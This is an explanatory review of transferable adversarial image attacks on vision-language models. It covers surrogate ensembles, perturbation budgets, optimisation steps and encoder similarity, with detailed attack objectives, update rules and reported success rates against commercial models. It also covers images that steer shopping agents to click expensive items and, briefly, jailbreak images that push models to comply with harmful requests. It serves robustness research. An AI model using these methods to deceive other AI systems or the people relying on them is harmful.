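# How surrogate models, perturbation budget, step count and compute affect transferable image attacks on vision-language models

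## How transfer attacks on vision-language models work and what their settings are

A transferable image attack slightly alters a picture so that an AI model misreads it. The attacker works out the alteration on other models that anyone can download. The targets are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and the open LLaVA and Qwen-VL models. For example, a person still sees a dog on a beach, perhaps with a faint grain, while the model describes a birthday cake.

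The attacker computes the alteration on open models, called surrogate models or surrogates, and then gives the altered picture to the victim model. The attack transfers if the alteration also misleads the victim. Researchers mostly build such attacks to test how robust commercial models are, but Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, also list protective uses, namely harder CAPTCHAs, facial privacy and keeping pictures out of unauthorised AI training.

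Success rates in published experiments range from almost zero to almost 100%. Some researchers attribute this spread to the number of surrogates, others to how carefully the surrogates were chosen, and others to the attack objective, which is the quantity the attacker's computation tries to increase. All of these attacks follow the same basic procedure and share a few numerical settings.

### Vision encoders and embeddings

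A vision-language model usually has two main parts. The vision encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the language model writes its answer from that embedding and the user's text. Developers often take a ready-made encoder and fit its output to the language model (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*). In this design the language model never receives the pixels, so a large enough shift in the embedding will change its description of the image. Most attacks therefore target only the encoder.

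The best-known encoder is CLIP, which is trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two embeddings are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Encoders differ in how they were trained. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) sort them into three kinds in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the attack MPCAttack. CLIP was trained on pairs of images and captions. The encoder in InternVL3, an open vision-language model, was trained together with a language model. DINOv2 was trained on images alone. Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches before processing it. The patch size is the length of a patch's side in pixels. ViT-B/16, for example, is a base-sized vision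 transformer with 16-pixel patches.

Victim models also differ in their encoders. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists the encoders of several open models: LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14, BLIP-2 uses the related EVA-CLIP, InternVL3 uses its own InternViT, and Kimi-VL uses MoonViT. An attack on LLaVA with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate comes close to attacking the victim directly, because the two share an encoder. The makers of commercial models do not publish their weights, so an attacker can only guess how similar the surrogates are to the victim.

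### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the AttackVLM attack, used these three parts to describe attacks on vision-language models.

A transfer attacker has no access to the victim model's weights or gradients and sees none of its outputs while making the image. In a query-based attack, by contrast, the attacker sends the victim many trial images and infers from its answers which changes help. AttackVLM also had a second, query-based stage, which improved its results but falls outside the transfer setting.

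An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong description of the image. A targeted attack must make the model describe a particular other image instead, which is much harder.

The attacker may change an image's pixels within a fixed limit, called the perturbation budget, but may not change the user's text. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) applies a strict version of these rules to AI assistants that store pictures in long-term memory. The attacker in that paper can only alter images on their way to the assistant, for instance through a compromised image host, and cannot see the model, the stored memories or the response logs.

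Experimenters do not always follow the rule about outputs. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced M-Attack, used a pixel step size of 0.75 against Claude 3.5 and 1 against every other victim. An attacker who had never seen an answer from Claude would have no reason to treat it differently. Some published success rates therefore reflect slightly more knowledge of the victim than the formal threat model allows.

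### The objective

Let x be the source image, which the attacker will alter, and t the target image, whose content the victim should report. The perturbation δ (delta) is the set of changes to the pixel values of x. Given M surrogate encoders E₁ to E_M, the attacker looks for the δ that solves this problem, in the form that Shahgir and colleagues give it:

maximise (1/M) · Σᵢ cos( Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(t) ), with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

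The altered source's embedding should be as close as possible to the target's, on average over the surrogates, while no pixel value changes by more than ε (epsilon). This formula maximises a similarity, but some papers equivalently minimise a distance.

Two of the settings appear in the formula. One is the surrogate set, also called the ensemble when it has several members, and the other is epsilon, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an epsilon of 16 lets each value rise or fall by up to about 6% of the full range. The limit applies to each value separately (an ℓ∞ constraint), so an attacker may change every value by the full amount. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the size Li and colleagues used for M-Attack, has 150,528 values.

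The formula does not include the victim model. Averaging over surrogates relies on a hypothesis that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) stated for image classifiers in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, that an image that misleads several models at once is more likely to mislead another model too. There is good evidence for this hypothesis, but a high score on the surrogates is still only a proxy for success against the victim.

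### One update, step by step

Attackers compute the perturbation by repeatedly making small updates to it. M-Attack starts from the unaltered source image, while many other attacks first add random noise within the perturbation budget.

Each update begins with a random crop of the picture, enlarged back to full size. In M-Attack the crop covers between half and all of the image. Every surrogate computes an embedding of this crop, and the program averages the similarities to the target. It then computes the gradient g of that average, which gives for every pixel value the direction in which a small change would raise the similarity, and by how much. The simplest update rule keeps the direction and throws away the amount:

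δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε )

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 where the gradient is zero, as it is outside the crop. Every affected pixel value therefore moves by the same distance, the step size α (alpha). Clipping enforces the budget by setting any value that would move more than ε from the original back to exactly ε away. Liu and colleagues also clipped pixel values to the range 0 to 255 to keep the image valid.

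The remaining settings are alpha, the number of steps and the number of crops per step. Alpha is how far a pixel value moves in one update, and each step is one update. The number of crops is how many different views of the image the program averages the gradient over before each update. M-Attack uses one crop per step. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents its successor, M-Attack-V2, which uses ten. The number of gradient computations is the product of steps, surrogates and crops, so 300 steps with three surrogates and one crop require 900, while 300 steps with four surrogates and ten crops require 12,000.

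If epsilon is 16, alpha is 1 and the gradient pushes a pixel value upward from 100 at every step, the value reaches 116 after 16 steps. Further upward pushes change nothing, because clipping returns the value to 116. If the gradient later reverses, the value can fall to 84, which takes 32 steps. A run of 300 steps could therefore carry a pixel to its limit many times over. Most of the run goes into changing which pixels are raised and which are lowered, and very little into making the changes larger.

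Li and colleagues report that M-Attack changes pixel values by an average of about 7.7 levels out of the permitted 16. A pixel that moved up or down at random at every step, under the same clipping, would end about 8 levels from where it started. This similarity does not prove that M-Attack's pixels move at random, but it fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that successive gradients in M-Attack are almost unrelated. Most individual steps seem to cancel out, leaving a weak but consistent drift toward the target. Using more of the budget does not make up for a lack of that drift. SSA-CWA, an older attack in Li and colleagues' comparison, changed pixel values by an average of about 15 levels but succeeded on 9% of images against GPT-4o, compared with 95% for M-Attack.

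The step size, alpha, can matter even in a long run because some pixels keep changing direction. At alpha 0.25, a pixel pushed the same way at every step reaches the limit in 64 steps, well within 300, but one that keeps changing direction rarely gets there. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack's success rate on Gemini 3.8 Flash was 46% at alpha 0.25 and 86 to 87% at alpha 1 or above. Their own attack was far less sensitive to alpha. It also replaces the sign of the gradient with Adam, a common optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients and uses it to scale each pixel's move.

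### From image classifiers to chatbots

Transfer attacks are older than vision-language models. In 2016 Liu and colleagues tested five image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one of 1,000 labels, on 100 pictures. Untargeted attacks transferred easily. Targeted attacks computed on a single classifier produced the chosen label on a different classifier at most 4% of the time, and larger perturbations did not help. When they attacked four classifiers together, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11 to 46% of the pictures, depending on which classifier they held out. On Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose models they knew nothing about, 2% of the images computed on one classifier and 18% of those computed on several received labels close to the target.

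Those perturbations were large, with a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 30 levels in the ensemble images, more than any attack with epsilon 16 could produce. The study also found that the gradients of the different classifiers were nearly at right angles to each other, so knowing which step works against one model helps little in choosing a step for another. Yet the regions in which the models gave the correct label had similar boundaries. This bears on why ensembles help, because the models had adversarial directions in common that a single model's gradient did not point to.

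Zhao and colleagues brought targeted transfer to vision-language models in 2023 with AttackVLM. They started with a target sentence and tried two objectives. One matched the altered image directly to the sentence in CLIP's shared space of images and text. The other matched the altered image to an image generated from the sentence. Matching to the sentence scored much higher on the surrogate itself. With CLIP ViT-B/32, it raised the similarity between the altered image and the sentence to 0.570, compared with 0.302 for matching to the generated image. But matching to the generated image transferred better to the victim models. For MiniGPT-4, an open model, the similarity between its answers and the target sentence was 0.522 with image-to-image matching, 0.443 with image-to-text matching and 0.417 with no attack. Later attacks mostly adopted image-to-image matching for this reason. On LLaVA,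 however, the three figures were 0.400, 0.397 and 0.388, so neither objective achieved much by transfer alone.

Later in 2023 Dong and colleagues attacked commercial chatbots, chiefly Google's Bard. They used three surrogate encoders, epsilon 16 and 500 steps on 100 images, and Bard misdescribed the main object in 22% of them. The same images misled GPT-4V in 45% of cases, Bing Chat in 26% (it refused another 30%) and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot in 86%. When they made the images by attacking whole open vision-language models, including the language part, the success rate on Bard fell to 10%. They suggest this is because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do. The 22% is a common reference point in this literature, but it comes from an untargeted attack, which pushed the embedding away from the original picture without steering it toward a chosen target, so it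 is not directly comparable with later targeted figures.

### The common protocol

Later papers mostly report two metrics. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered images for which a language model judges the victim's description close enough to the target's. The keyword matching rate (KMR) is the share whose description contains at least a set fraction of the target's keywords, usually a quarter, half or all.

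The settings have converged as well. AttackVLM used an epsilon of 8, which its paper calls the most common choice in the literature on adversarial images. Attacks on commercial models doubled that to 16, and runs have usually lasted 300 steps since M-Attack.

| Attack | Source | Year | Surrogates | Epsilon | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | Zhao and colleagues | 2023 | 1 | 8 | 100 |
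| Attack on Bard | Dong and colleagues | 2023 | 3 | 16 | 500 |
| M-Attack | Li and colleagues | 2025 | 3 | 16 | 300 |
| M-Attack-V2 | Zhao and colleagues | 2026 | 4 | 16 | 300 |
| MPCAttack | Li and colleagues | 2026 | 5 | 16 | 300 |

Shahgir and colleagues, who compare several attacks under the same conditions, also run 300 steps by default and use sets of three and five encoders. There are exceptions, such as Bouzidi and colleagues, who ran 1,000 steps on three CLIP surrogates.

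A shared protocol makes attacks easier to compare but gives little information about how the settings affect success. M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 were tested at only three values of epsilon (4, 8 and 16), and M-Attack-V2 was tested at 100 to 500 steps. Shahgir and colleagues ran up to 600 steps and cite earlier work in which success kept rising past 1,000. These tests also tend to change one setting while keeping the others at their defaults. A table of success at epsilon 4, 8 and 16 therefore covers only runs of about 300 steps with one surrogate set. It doesn't show whether 2,000 steps at epsilon 8, or ten surrogates instead of four, would make up for the smaller budget.

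## The case for using more surrogate models

Most current attacks use three to five surrogates, and few experiments have used many more. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the 2016 study of five classifiers) makes the most direct case for using more surrogates. It argues that success rises predictably with the number of surrogates, and that researchers should focus on large ensembles instead of intricate algorithms for small ones.

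### Surrogates as training data

The argument starts from an analogy with machine learning. A model trained on too few examples fits their quirks and fails on new ones, and adding examples pushes it toward what they have in common. Here, the perturbation is what is trained, the surrogates are the training examples, and the victim is the new example. A perturbation computed on one surrogate may exploit a weakness peculiar to that surrogate, but one that works on fifty must exploit something they share.

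To make this precise, Liu and colleagues imagine a large population of models. Let ℓ(f, x) be the loss of the altered image x on model f, which is low when f gives the answer the attacker wants. Two averages matter, where T is the number of surrogates (M in the earlier formula):

population loss: L(x) = average of ℓ(f, x) over all models f

ensemble loss: L_T(x) = (1/T) · [ ℓ(f₁, x) + … + ℓ(f_T, x) ]

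The attacker wants a low population loss but can only compute the ensemble loss. Let x* be the image that minimises the population loss and x̂ the image that minimises the ensemble loss. The excess loss, L(x̂) − L(x*), is the increase in population loss that comes from having only T models.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem states that if the surrogates are independent random draws from the population, and x̂ approaches x* as T grows, then for large T the distance between the two images shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and the excess loss in proportion to 1/T. Four times as many surrogates would halve the distance and quarter the excess loss. The proof has four steps:

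1. At its minimum a smooth function has zero slope, so L is flat at x* and L_T is flat at x̂.
2. The slope of L_T at x* is an average of T independent random terms whose mean is zero. By the central limit theorem, its typical size falls as 1/√T.
3. This leftover slope pushes the minimum of L_T away from x* by a proportional distance, which therefore also falls as 1/√T.
4. Near its minimum L curves upward like a bowl, so the excess loss grows with the square of the distance. Squaring 1/√T gives 1/T.

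This is the standard analysis of how a statistical estimate improves with more data. The algebra is correct, but the assumptions fit image attacks less well. Step 1 requires a minimum where the slope of the loss is zero, but an attacker with a perturbation budget often stops at the edge of the budget, where the loss would still fall if the pixels could change more.

The theorem is also informative only at ensemble sizes that nobody has tried. For the usual classification loss, the paper gives the excess loss as roughly D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 pixel values, so 64 surrogates would leave an excess loss of about 1,176. The losses in the paper's experiments range from 0 to about 10, and the formula gives a value below 10 only when T exceeds about 7,500.

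A small excess loss also doesn't guarantee success. It means that the attack is nearly as good as the best possible attack on the whole population, but if no perturbation within the budget misleads most models, even the best attack will fail. Liu and colleagues treat the theorem as a sign of convergence that is not directly related to their measurements. The case for more surrogates therefore has to rest on the measurements.

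### The empirical law

The main experiment used 64 image classifiers as surrogates, from AlexNet, a small network of 2012, to vision transformers. The researchers drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 of them and attacked seven other classifiers. They used 100 images, five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), epsilon 8 and 40 steps. Plotted against the logarithm of T, the success rates lay close to a straight line:

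ASR = a · log T + C

With base-2 logarithms, a is the number of percentage points by which the success rate rises each time the number of surrogates doubles, and C is the success rate with a single surrogate. According to the paper, a depends on the victim's architecture, and C depends on the architecture, the attack's settings and the target label.

If a is 5 points, going from one surrogate to two adds 5 points, and so does going from 32 to 64. The fourth surrogate adds about 2 points and the sixty-fourth about a tenth of a point. Because success follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis, the number of surrogates has to grow exponentially to keep success rising at a steady rate. This is nearly the opposite of exponential convergence, which is how Liu and colleagues describe it. The line must also flatten eventually, since success cannot pass 100%. In the untargeted version of the experiment,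 the researchers lowered epsilon to 2 because success otherwise quickly reached that ceiling.

The fit is good but not tight. The paper reports mean squared errors of 0.0023 to 0.0040 on a scale from 0 to 1, or typical deviations of 5 to 6 percentage points. It also reports that results varied widely at small T, depending on which models were drawn. Nearly all practical attacks use small ensembles, so the law gives only a rough average for them.

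Some of the gain from using more surrogates may come from extra optimisation rather than from the variety of models. The number of steps stayed at 40 for every ensemble size, so 64 surrogates received 64 times as many gradient computations as one. The algorithm also makes a small update to the image after each surrogate, so a run made 40 of these updates with one surrogate and 2,560 with 64. A control run with one surrogate and 64 times as many steps would help to separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one.

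The trend extended beyond ordinary classifiers. Large ensembles raised success by more than 30% against DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to clean pictures before classification, and by more than 20% against classifiers trained to resist attacks. The same images, made with classifiers as surrogates, also misled three open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision. Small ensembles achieved little against any of them, and how quickly success rose as surrogates were added differed considerably between targets.

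For commercial victim models, the researchers replaced the classifiers with 12 CLIP encoders and matched embeddings, as the attacks in the previous section do. They tested nine vision-language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At epsilon 8, success again rose with the number of encoders and passed 30% for most target labels. An attack counted as a success only if the model's description said the target object was present and didn't mention noise or signs of editing. The paper's headline figure of over 90% against GPT-4o comes from epsilon 16 and a looser test that required only a mention of the object, so the larger budget and easier test contributed to it along with the larger ensemble. Even under those conditions, only cats, ships and birds passed 90%, while the rate for cars was 52%.

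### Gradient conflict

Adding surrogates helps only if the attacker can combine their gradients, and simple averaging can fail. Liu and colleagues tested MI-FGSM, a widely used method that averages the surrogates' gradients, adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients (momentum) and changes each pixel according to the sign of the result. As they increased the number of surrogates, T, from 1 to 30, the average gradient after ten steps shrank toward zero. They call this gradient conflict and conjecture that the gradients of ordinary classifiers point in more or less random directions, so one model's gradient cancels another's.

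If T gradients of length 1 are all perpendicular to one another, as those in the 2016 study nearly were, their average has length 1/√T, or about 0.18 for 30 models.

Ensembles are also supposed to work by cancellation, which removes the parts of the gradients that differ between models and leaves the part they share. MI-FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so a small gradient moves the pixels as far as a large one. Cancellation hurts the attack when the shared part is so weak that leftover noise decides most of the signs.

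Several methods address this problem. The common weakness method (CWA), the one behind the scaling law, updates the image on one surrogate after another instead of averaging their gradients, then uses the total displacement as the direction for the whole step. This is meant to move the image to a region where the loss is flat and the models' optima lie close together. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes two others. SVRE uses the variation among the models' gradients to correct their average, and AdaEA changes each surrogate's weight to reduce the conflict.

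The straight-line law appeared only with methods of this kind (CWA and SVRE). MI-FGSM also improved with more surrogates, but it improved less and didn't follow the line. The law therefore depends on a suitable optimiser as well as a large ensemble, and the optimiser can matter as much as the ensemble. When the researchers replaced the plain momentum part of their attack with SSA, which averages gradients over copies of the image with altered frequency content, success against the classifier Swin-v2 rose from 44 to 65% for the target "car" and from 36 to 62% for "ship". At 5 points per doubling, an attacker would need about 16 times as many surrogates to match the smaller gain.

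It is less clear whether gradient conflict hinders attacks on CLIP encoders, because the shrinking gradients were measured on classifiers. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), an attack using a plain average of CLIP losses and a sign update kept improving as encoders were added, up to 16. That attack also averages over about a thousand images at each step, which removes some noise by itself.

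### Choosing surrogates from a large pool

X-Transfer is an attempt to get the benefit of many surrogates without running all of them at every step. It produces a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image. The attacker assembles a pool of N CLIP encoders and uses only k of them at each step, choosing those with the highest value of

Rᵢ + √( 2 · ln n / nᵢ )

Rᵢ is a running average of how poorly the perturbation has done on encoder i, nᵢ is the number of times the attacker has selected that encoder, and n is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders on which the perturbation still does poorly, and the second favours encoders the attacker has rarely selected. The rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts.

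Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations in untargeted attacks on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, at epsilon 12, and measured success as the relative loss of accuracy. Averaged over eight image collections, success was 48.4% with one surrogate and 69.2, 73.6 and 75.6% with pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders. The first four doublings added about 5 points each, the fifth 4.4 and the sixth only 2.0. However, the attacker also used more encoders per step with the larger pools (4, 8 and 16). Over this range the returns diminish faster than the logarithmic law predicts.

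The effect of using more surrogates against complete vision-language models depended on the task. Doubling the pool from 32 to 64 encoders strengthened the attack in all eight image captioning tests. With BLIP-2 on one dataset, the relative loss in caption quality rose from 52.9% to 64.1%. In question answering, the larger pool produced weaker attacks in five of eight tests.

With the pool of 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8. An ablation by Huang and colleagues suggests that most of the benefit came from having varied encoders to rotate through, although they mainly credit the preference for encoders that are hard to fool. Choosing encoders at random from the same pool gave 66.9%, a gain of 18.5 points over a single surrogate, and adding the preference raised the gain to 20.8 points. This is the paper's best evidence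 that more surrogates help. A smaller result on image classifiers also supports this. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an attack that selected three of four surrogates matched the average success of all four, at 45.2%, and selecting only two gave 44.4%.

However, the benefit of more surrogates depended on the rest of the attack, as it did with MI-FGSM. When Huang and colleagues combined their surrogate pool with the loss function of ETU, an earlier universal attack, the resulting attack transferred much less well.

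### Why the returns diminish

The theorem requires independent draws, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not independent. Their surrogate and victim classifiers are all public models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Seven of the 64 surrogates are versions of the VGG architecture, and eight are versions of RegNet. Seven of the 12 CLIP encoders were trained on the same collection of captioned images, LAION-2B.

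Elementary statistics shows what this does to an average. Suppose each surrogate's gradient departs from the population's by a random amount with variance σ², and any two surrogates' departures have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of T surrogates is then

σ² · [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/T ]

If the surrogates are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and the variance falls toward zero as the attacker adds more of them. If ρ is 0.3, four surrogates reduce the variance to 48% of its original value, and 64 reduce it only to 31%. Adding more similar models can never bring it below 30%. The value 0.3 is only an illustration, but any positive correlation sets a lower limit on the variance. A new surrogate therefore helps most when it differs from those already in the ensemble.

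Older work on classifiers also found that attacks transfer better with more surrogates. In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023), which introduced AdaEA, four surrogates beat two by around 20% on average. But ensembles made up only of convolutional networks transferred poorly to vision transformers.

In two 2026 experiments on commercial vision-language models, the gains from adding surrogates leveled off early. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacked shopping agents, which are AI systems that read a screenshot and choose where to click. Using whole vision-language models as surrogates, they altered the photograph of an expensive product so that an agent told to buy the cheapest item would click on the expensive one. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 13% of cases with Qwen-VL alone, 16% with LLaVA-1.6 alone,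 and 41% with both. Adding MiniGPT-4 raised the rate to 43%, and adding InternVL raised it to 45%.

Adding the second surrogate raised the success rate by at least 25 percentage points, and the later ones added almost nothing by comparison. The 45% may come from all four models or from the first pair plus InternVL, but the conclusion is the same. With 200 test scenarios, the difference between 41% and 45% is eight clicks. Qian and Kang suggest that two strong surrogates capture most of what CLIP-based models have in common. Success in this simplified test means one click, so the rates are not comparable with those for image descriptions.

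The other experiment, in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used descriptions. It varied the number of CLIP surrogates in the paper's own method, O-Attack, at epsilon 16 and averaged the success rates over six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The average was 60.0% with one surrogate, 70.3% or 74.9% with two, depending on the pair, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. A logarithmic line through the results for one and three surrogates predicts a gain of 5.6 points from the fourth, but the actual gain was 0.8. The fourth surrogate was a second ViT-B/32, trained on different data from the first. Adding it raised success against GPT-5.4 by 4.8 points and lowered it against Gemini 3.1 by 2.9.

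| Source | What counts as success | Number of surrogates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Relative loss of accuracy in CLIP encoders | 1; pools of 16, 32, 64 | 48.4%; 69.2%, 73.6%, 75.6% |
| Qian and Kang | GPT-4o clicks on the expensive item | 1; 2; the pair plus further models | 13 or 16%; 41%; 43 and 45% |
| Nie and colleagues | Description close to the target, six commercial models | 1; 2; 3; 4 | 60.0%; 70.3 or 74.9%; 81.4%; 82.2% |

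All three experiments support using several surrogates instead of one, but none shows that a large ensemble of similar encoders would be much better than a small, varied one.

Larger ensembles helped even less with images meant to change how a model behaves, such as by making it comply with harmful requests, rather than what it reports seeing. A 2024 study led by Rylan Schaeffer found that these images rarely transferred between vision-language models, even when ensembles were used to make them. Nie and colleagues cite that study and a 2026 follow-up as evidence that attacks often lose much of their effect on unseen models.

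### How far one surrogate can go

The title of *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ensembles are unnecessary. The paper's attack, UnivIntruder, uses a single CLIP ViT-B/32 to compute a universal perturbation toward a text concept, such as "hen". The perturbation is optimised to raise images' similarity to the target word and lower their similarity to a list of other words. During optimisation, the attack randomly shifts, rotates, rescales and flips the altered images and blanks out patches of them.

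Most of the victims were image classifiers, 85 in all, and the default epsilon for those tests was 32, twice the usual budget for attacks on commercial models. The attack's average success rate on ImageNet classifiers was 69.7%. Three earlier attacks that used the same CLIP model as their surrogate averaged at most 28.2%, so the method accounts for much of the result. Without the random transformations, success on four types of ImageNet classifier fell from 63–85% to 0.4–12%. Varying the image seems to have some of the same effect as varying the surrogate in an ensemble, since both prevent the perturbation from depending on the details of one computation.

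Xu and colleagues also tested three commercial vision-language models on 100 images at epsilon 16. By their count, the attack fooled Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 80% of cases, GPT-4 in 64% and GPT-4o in 54%, including answers that named both the hen and the original subject. The models named only the hen in 52%, 34% and 16% of cases, respectively. GPT-4o mentioned the original subject in 80% of its answers, and in 24% it described the hen as an unnatural layer over the picture.

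## The case for choosing surrogate models carefully

The second view is that the choice of surrogates matters more than their number. A perturbation transfers when the victim's encoder responds to it much as the surrogate did, which depends on the two encoders' architectures, patch sizes and training data. If this is right, one surrogate that closely resembles the victim can work better than dozens that don't. But an attacker can check the resemblance only when the victim's encoder is public, so the evidence is clearest for open models.

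### When the surrogate matches the victim's encoder

*Grounding-Driven Attack* tested four untargeted attacks against LLaVA, running each with four surrogates in turn. One surrogate was LLaVA's own encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. The others were CLIP ViT-B/16, DINOv2-B and SigLIP, which learns from captioned images as CLIP does but with a different loss. The attacks were the paper's own (GDA), an earlier one called VT-Attack, the 2023 attack on Bard, and one from *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023). An attack succeeded if a judge decided that LLaVA's caption no longer fitted the original picture.

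| Surrogate | Cui and colleagues | Attack on Bard | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LLaVA's encoder) | 41.8% | 38.4% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.4% | 21.0% | 28.4% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 19.8% | 24.6% | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 16.0% | 16.4% | 19.2% | 19.6% |

Every attack worked best with the matching encoder, and the choice of encoder outweighed the choice of attack. The best attack on CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 36.6%, less than the weakest attack on CLIP ViT-L/14. With GDA, switching from DINOv2-B to CLIP ViT-L/14 added 36 points. At 5 points per doubling, the illustrative rate used earlier for the logarithmic law, an attacker would need more than a hundred surrogates to gain as much. (One cell is doubtful. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the paper gives identical results for VT-Attack and the attack by Cui and colleagues on all seven of its measures, which looks like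 a copying error.)

The attacks that used DINOv2-B as the surrogate may have had almost no effect. The paper measures how well LLaVA's captions fit the original pictures by averaging similarity scores from several CLIP models. Captions of unaltered pictures scored 0.315, and captions of pictures altered with DINOv2-B scored 0.316 to 0.318. The 16 to 20% in the table may therefore be mostly captions that the judge would have rejected without an attack. GDA with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate lowered the score to 0.297.

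A matching encoder does not guarantee success, however. OpenFlamingo, another open vision-language model, also uses CLIP ViT-L/14, and GDA succeeded on 99.8% of images against it, compared with 55.4% against LLaVA. The two models' captions of unaltered pictures scored about equally well, so weaker captioning at the outset does not explain the gap. A matching surrogate meets only the first of the paper's two conditions for transfer, which is that the perturbation must change the output of the victim's encoder. That change must then carry through the rest of the model and alter the text.

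In Cui and colleagues' harshest test on LLaVA, the encoder's accuracy as a classifier fell from 89% to 0.15%, while LLaVA's accuracy on questions about the pictures fell only from 78% to 45%. They had aimed the perturbation at the main object in each picture, and LLaVA could often still answer questions about something else.

An attack computed on a whole vision-language model can fit its surrogate even more closely. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, an end-to-end attack computed on BLIP-2 succeeded on 84.4% of images when BLIP-2 was also the victim. The best attack computed on CLIP ViT-L/14 reached 38.6% against BLIP-2. But the images from the BLIP-2 attack misled LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL in only 23 to 28% of cases.

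### How transfer weakens between encoder families

Attackers targeting commercial models need to know how much less often an attack succeeds when the surrogate only approximately matches the target. Qian and Kang took a first look at this with the images they had made to mislead shopping agents. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases on the reference encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, compared with 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT.

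Qian and Kang call this a preliminary probe and warn against reading the figures as definitive estimates. The 82% figure is also their main result with full access to the victim model, so the drop may reflect the loss of that access as well as the change of encoder.

The results from *Grounding-Driven Attack* (GDA) don't reproduce this ranking, although it is plausible because EVA-CLIP is more closely related to CLIP than InternViT is. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, GDA succeeded on 38.6% of images against BLIP-2, which uses EVA-CLIP, and on 41.2% against InternVL3, which uses InternViT. How closely two encoders are related is therefore only a rough guide to how well attacks transfer between them, at least when the target encoder feeds a language model.

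A more direct approach is to measure the resemblance. Nie and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether two encoders agree about which images are alike. Both encoders process the same images, and their outputs form two tables, X and Y, with one row per image and each column centred on zero. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two encoders arrange the images in the same pattern, even if one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. The embeddings need not have the same length.

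Nie and colleagues used 1,000 captioned photographs to compare the last five layers of two CLIP surrogates with those of the encoders in LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. For CLIP G/14 and InternVL-3.5, some pairs of slightly earlier layers were more alike than the final layers. Comparing only the final embeddings, which most attacks use, could therefore underrate a surrogate.

Encoders also differ in which parts of an image influence them most, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* presents this as a reason for poor transfer. The researchers marked the most influential 20% of patches for each model, then measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of patches marked for both by the number marked for at least one. LLaVA's overlap was 0.112 with CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.109 with CLIP ViT-B/16, about the same as the 0.111 expected from two random choices of 20%. The low overlap may help explain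 why even a matching surrogate often fails, but it cannot explain why CLIP ViT-L/14 was a much better surrogate than CLIP ViT-B/16.

### Patch size and the transfer matrix

Zhao and colleagues made the most systematic study of surrogate choice when they selected the ensemble for M-Attack-V2. They tested ten encoders: six CLIP models, three sizes of DINOv2 and the encoder of BLIP-2. They used each one alone as the surrogate to alter 1,000 images, then measured how far the images' embeddings moved toward the target in each of the other nine. The test used only open encoders and left out the method's extra crops and auxiliary target images.

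The CLIP part of the matrix is below. Rows are surrogates, and columns are the encoders that receive the images. Models marked "LAION" were trained on the LAION images, and the others are OpenAI's originals. The scores describe embeddings and are not success rates.

| Surrogate | L/14 | L/14 LAION | B/16 | B/16 LAION | B/32 | B/32 LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
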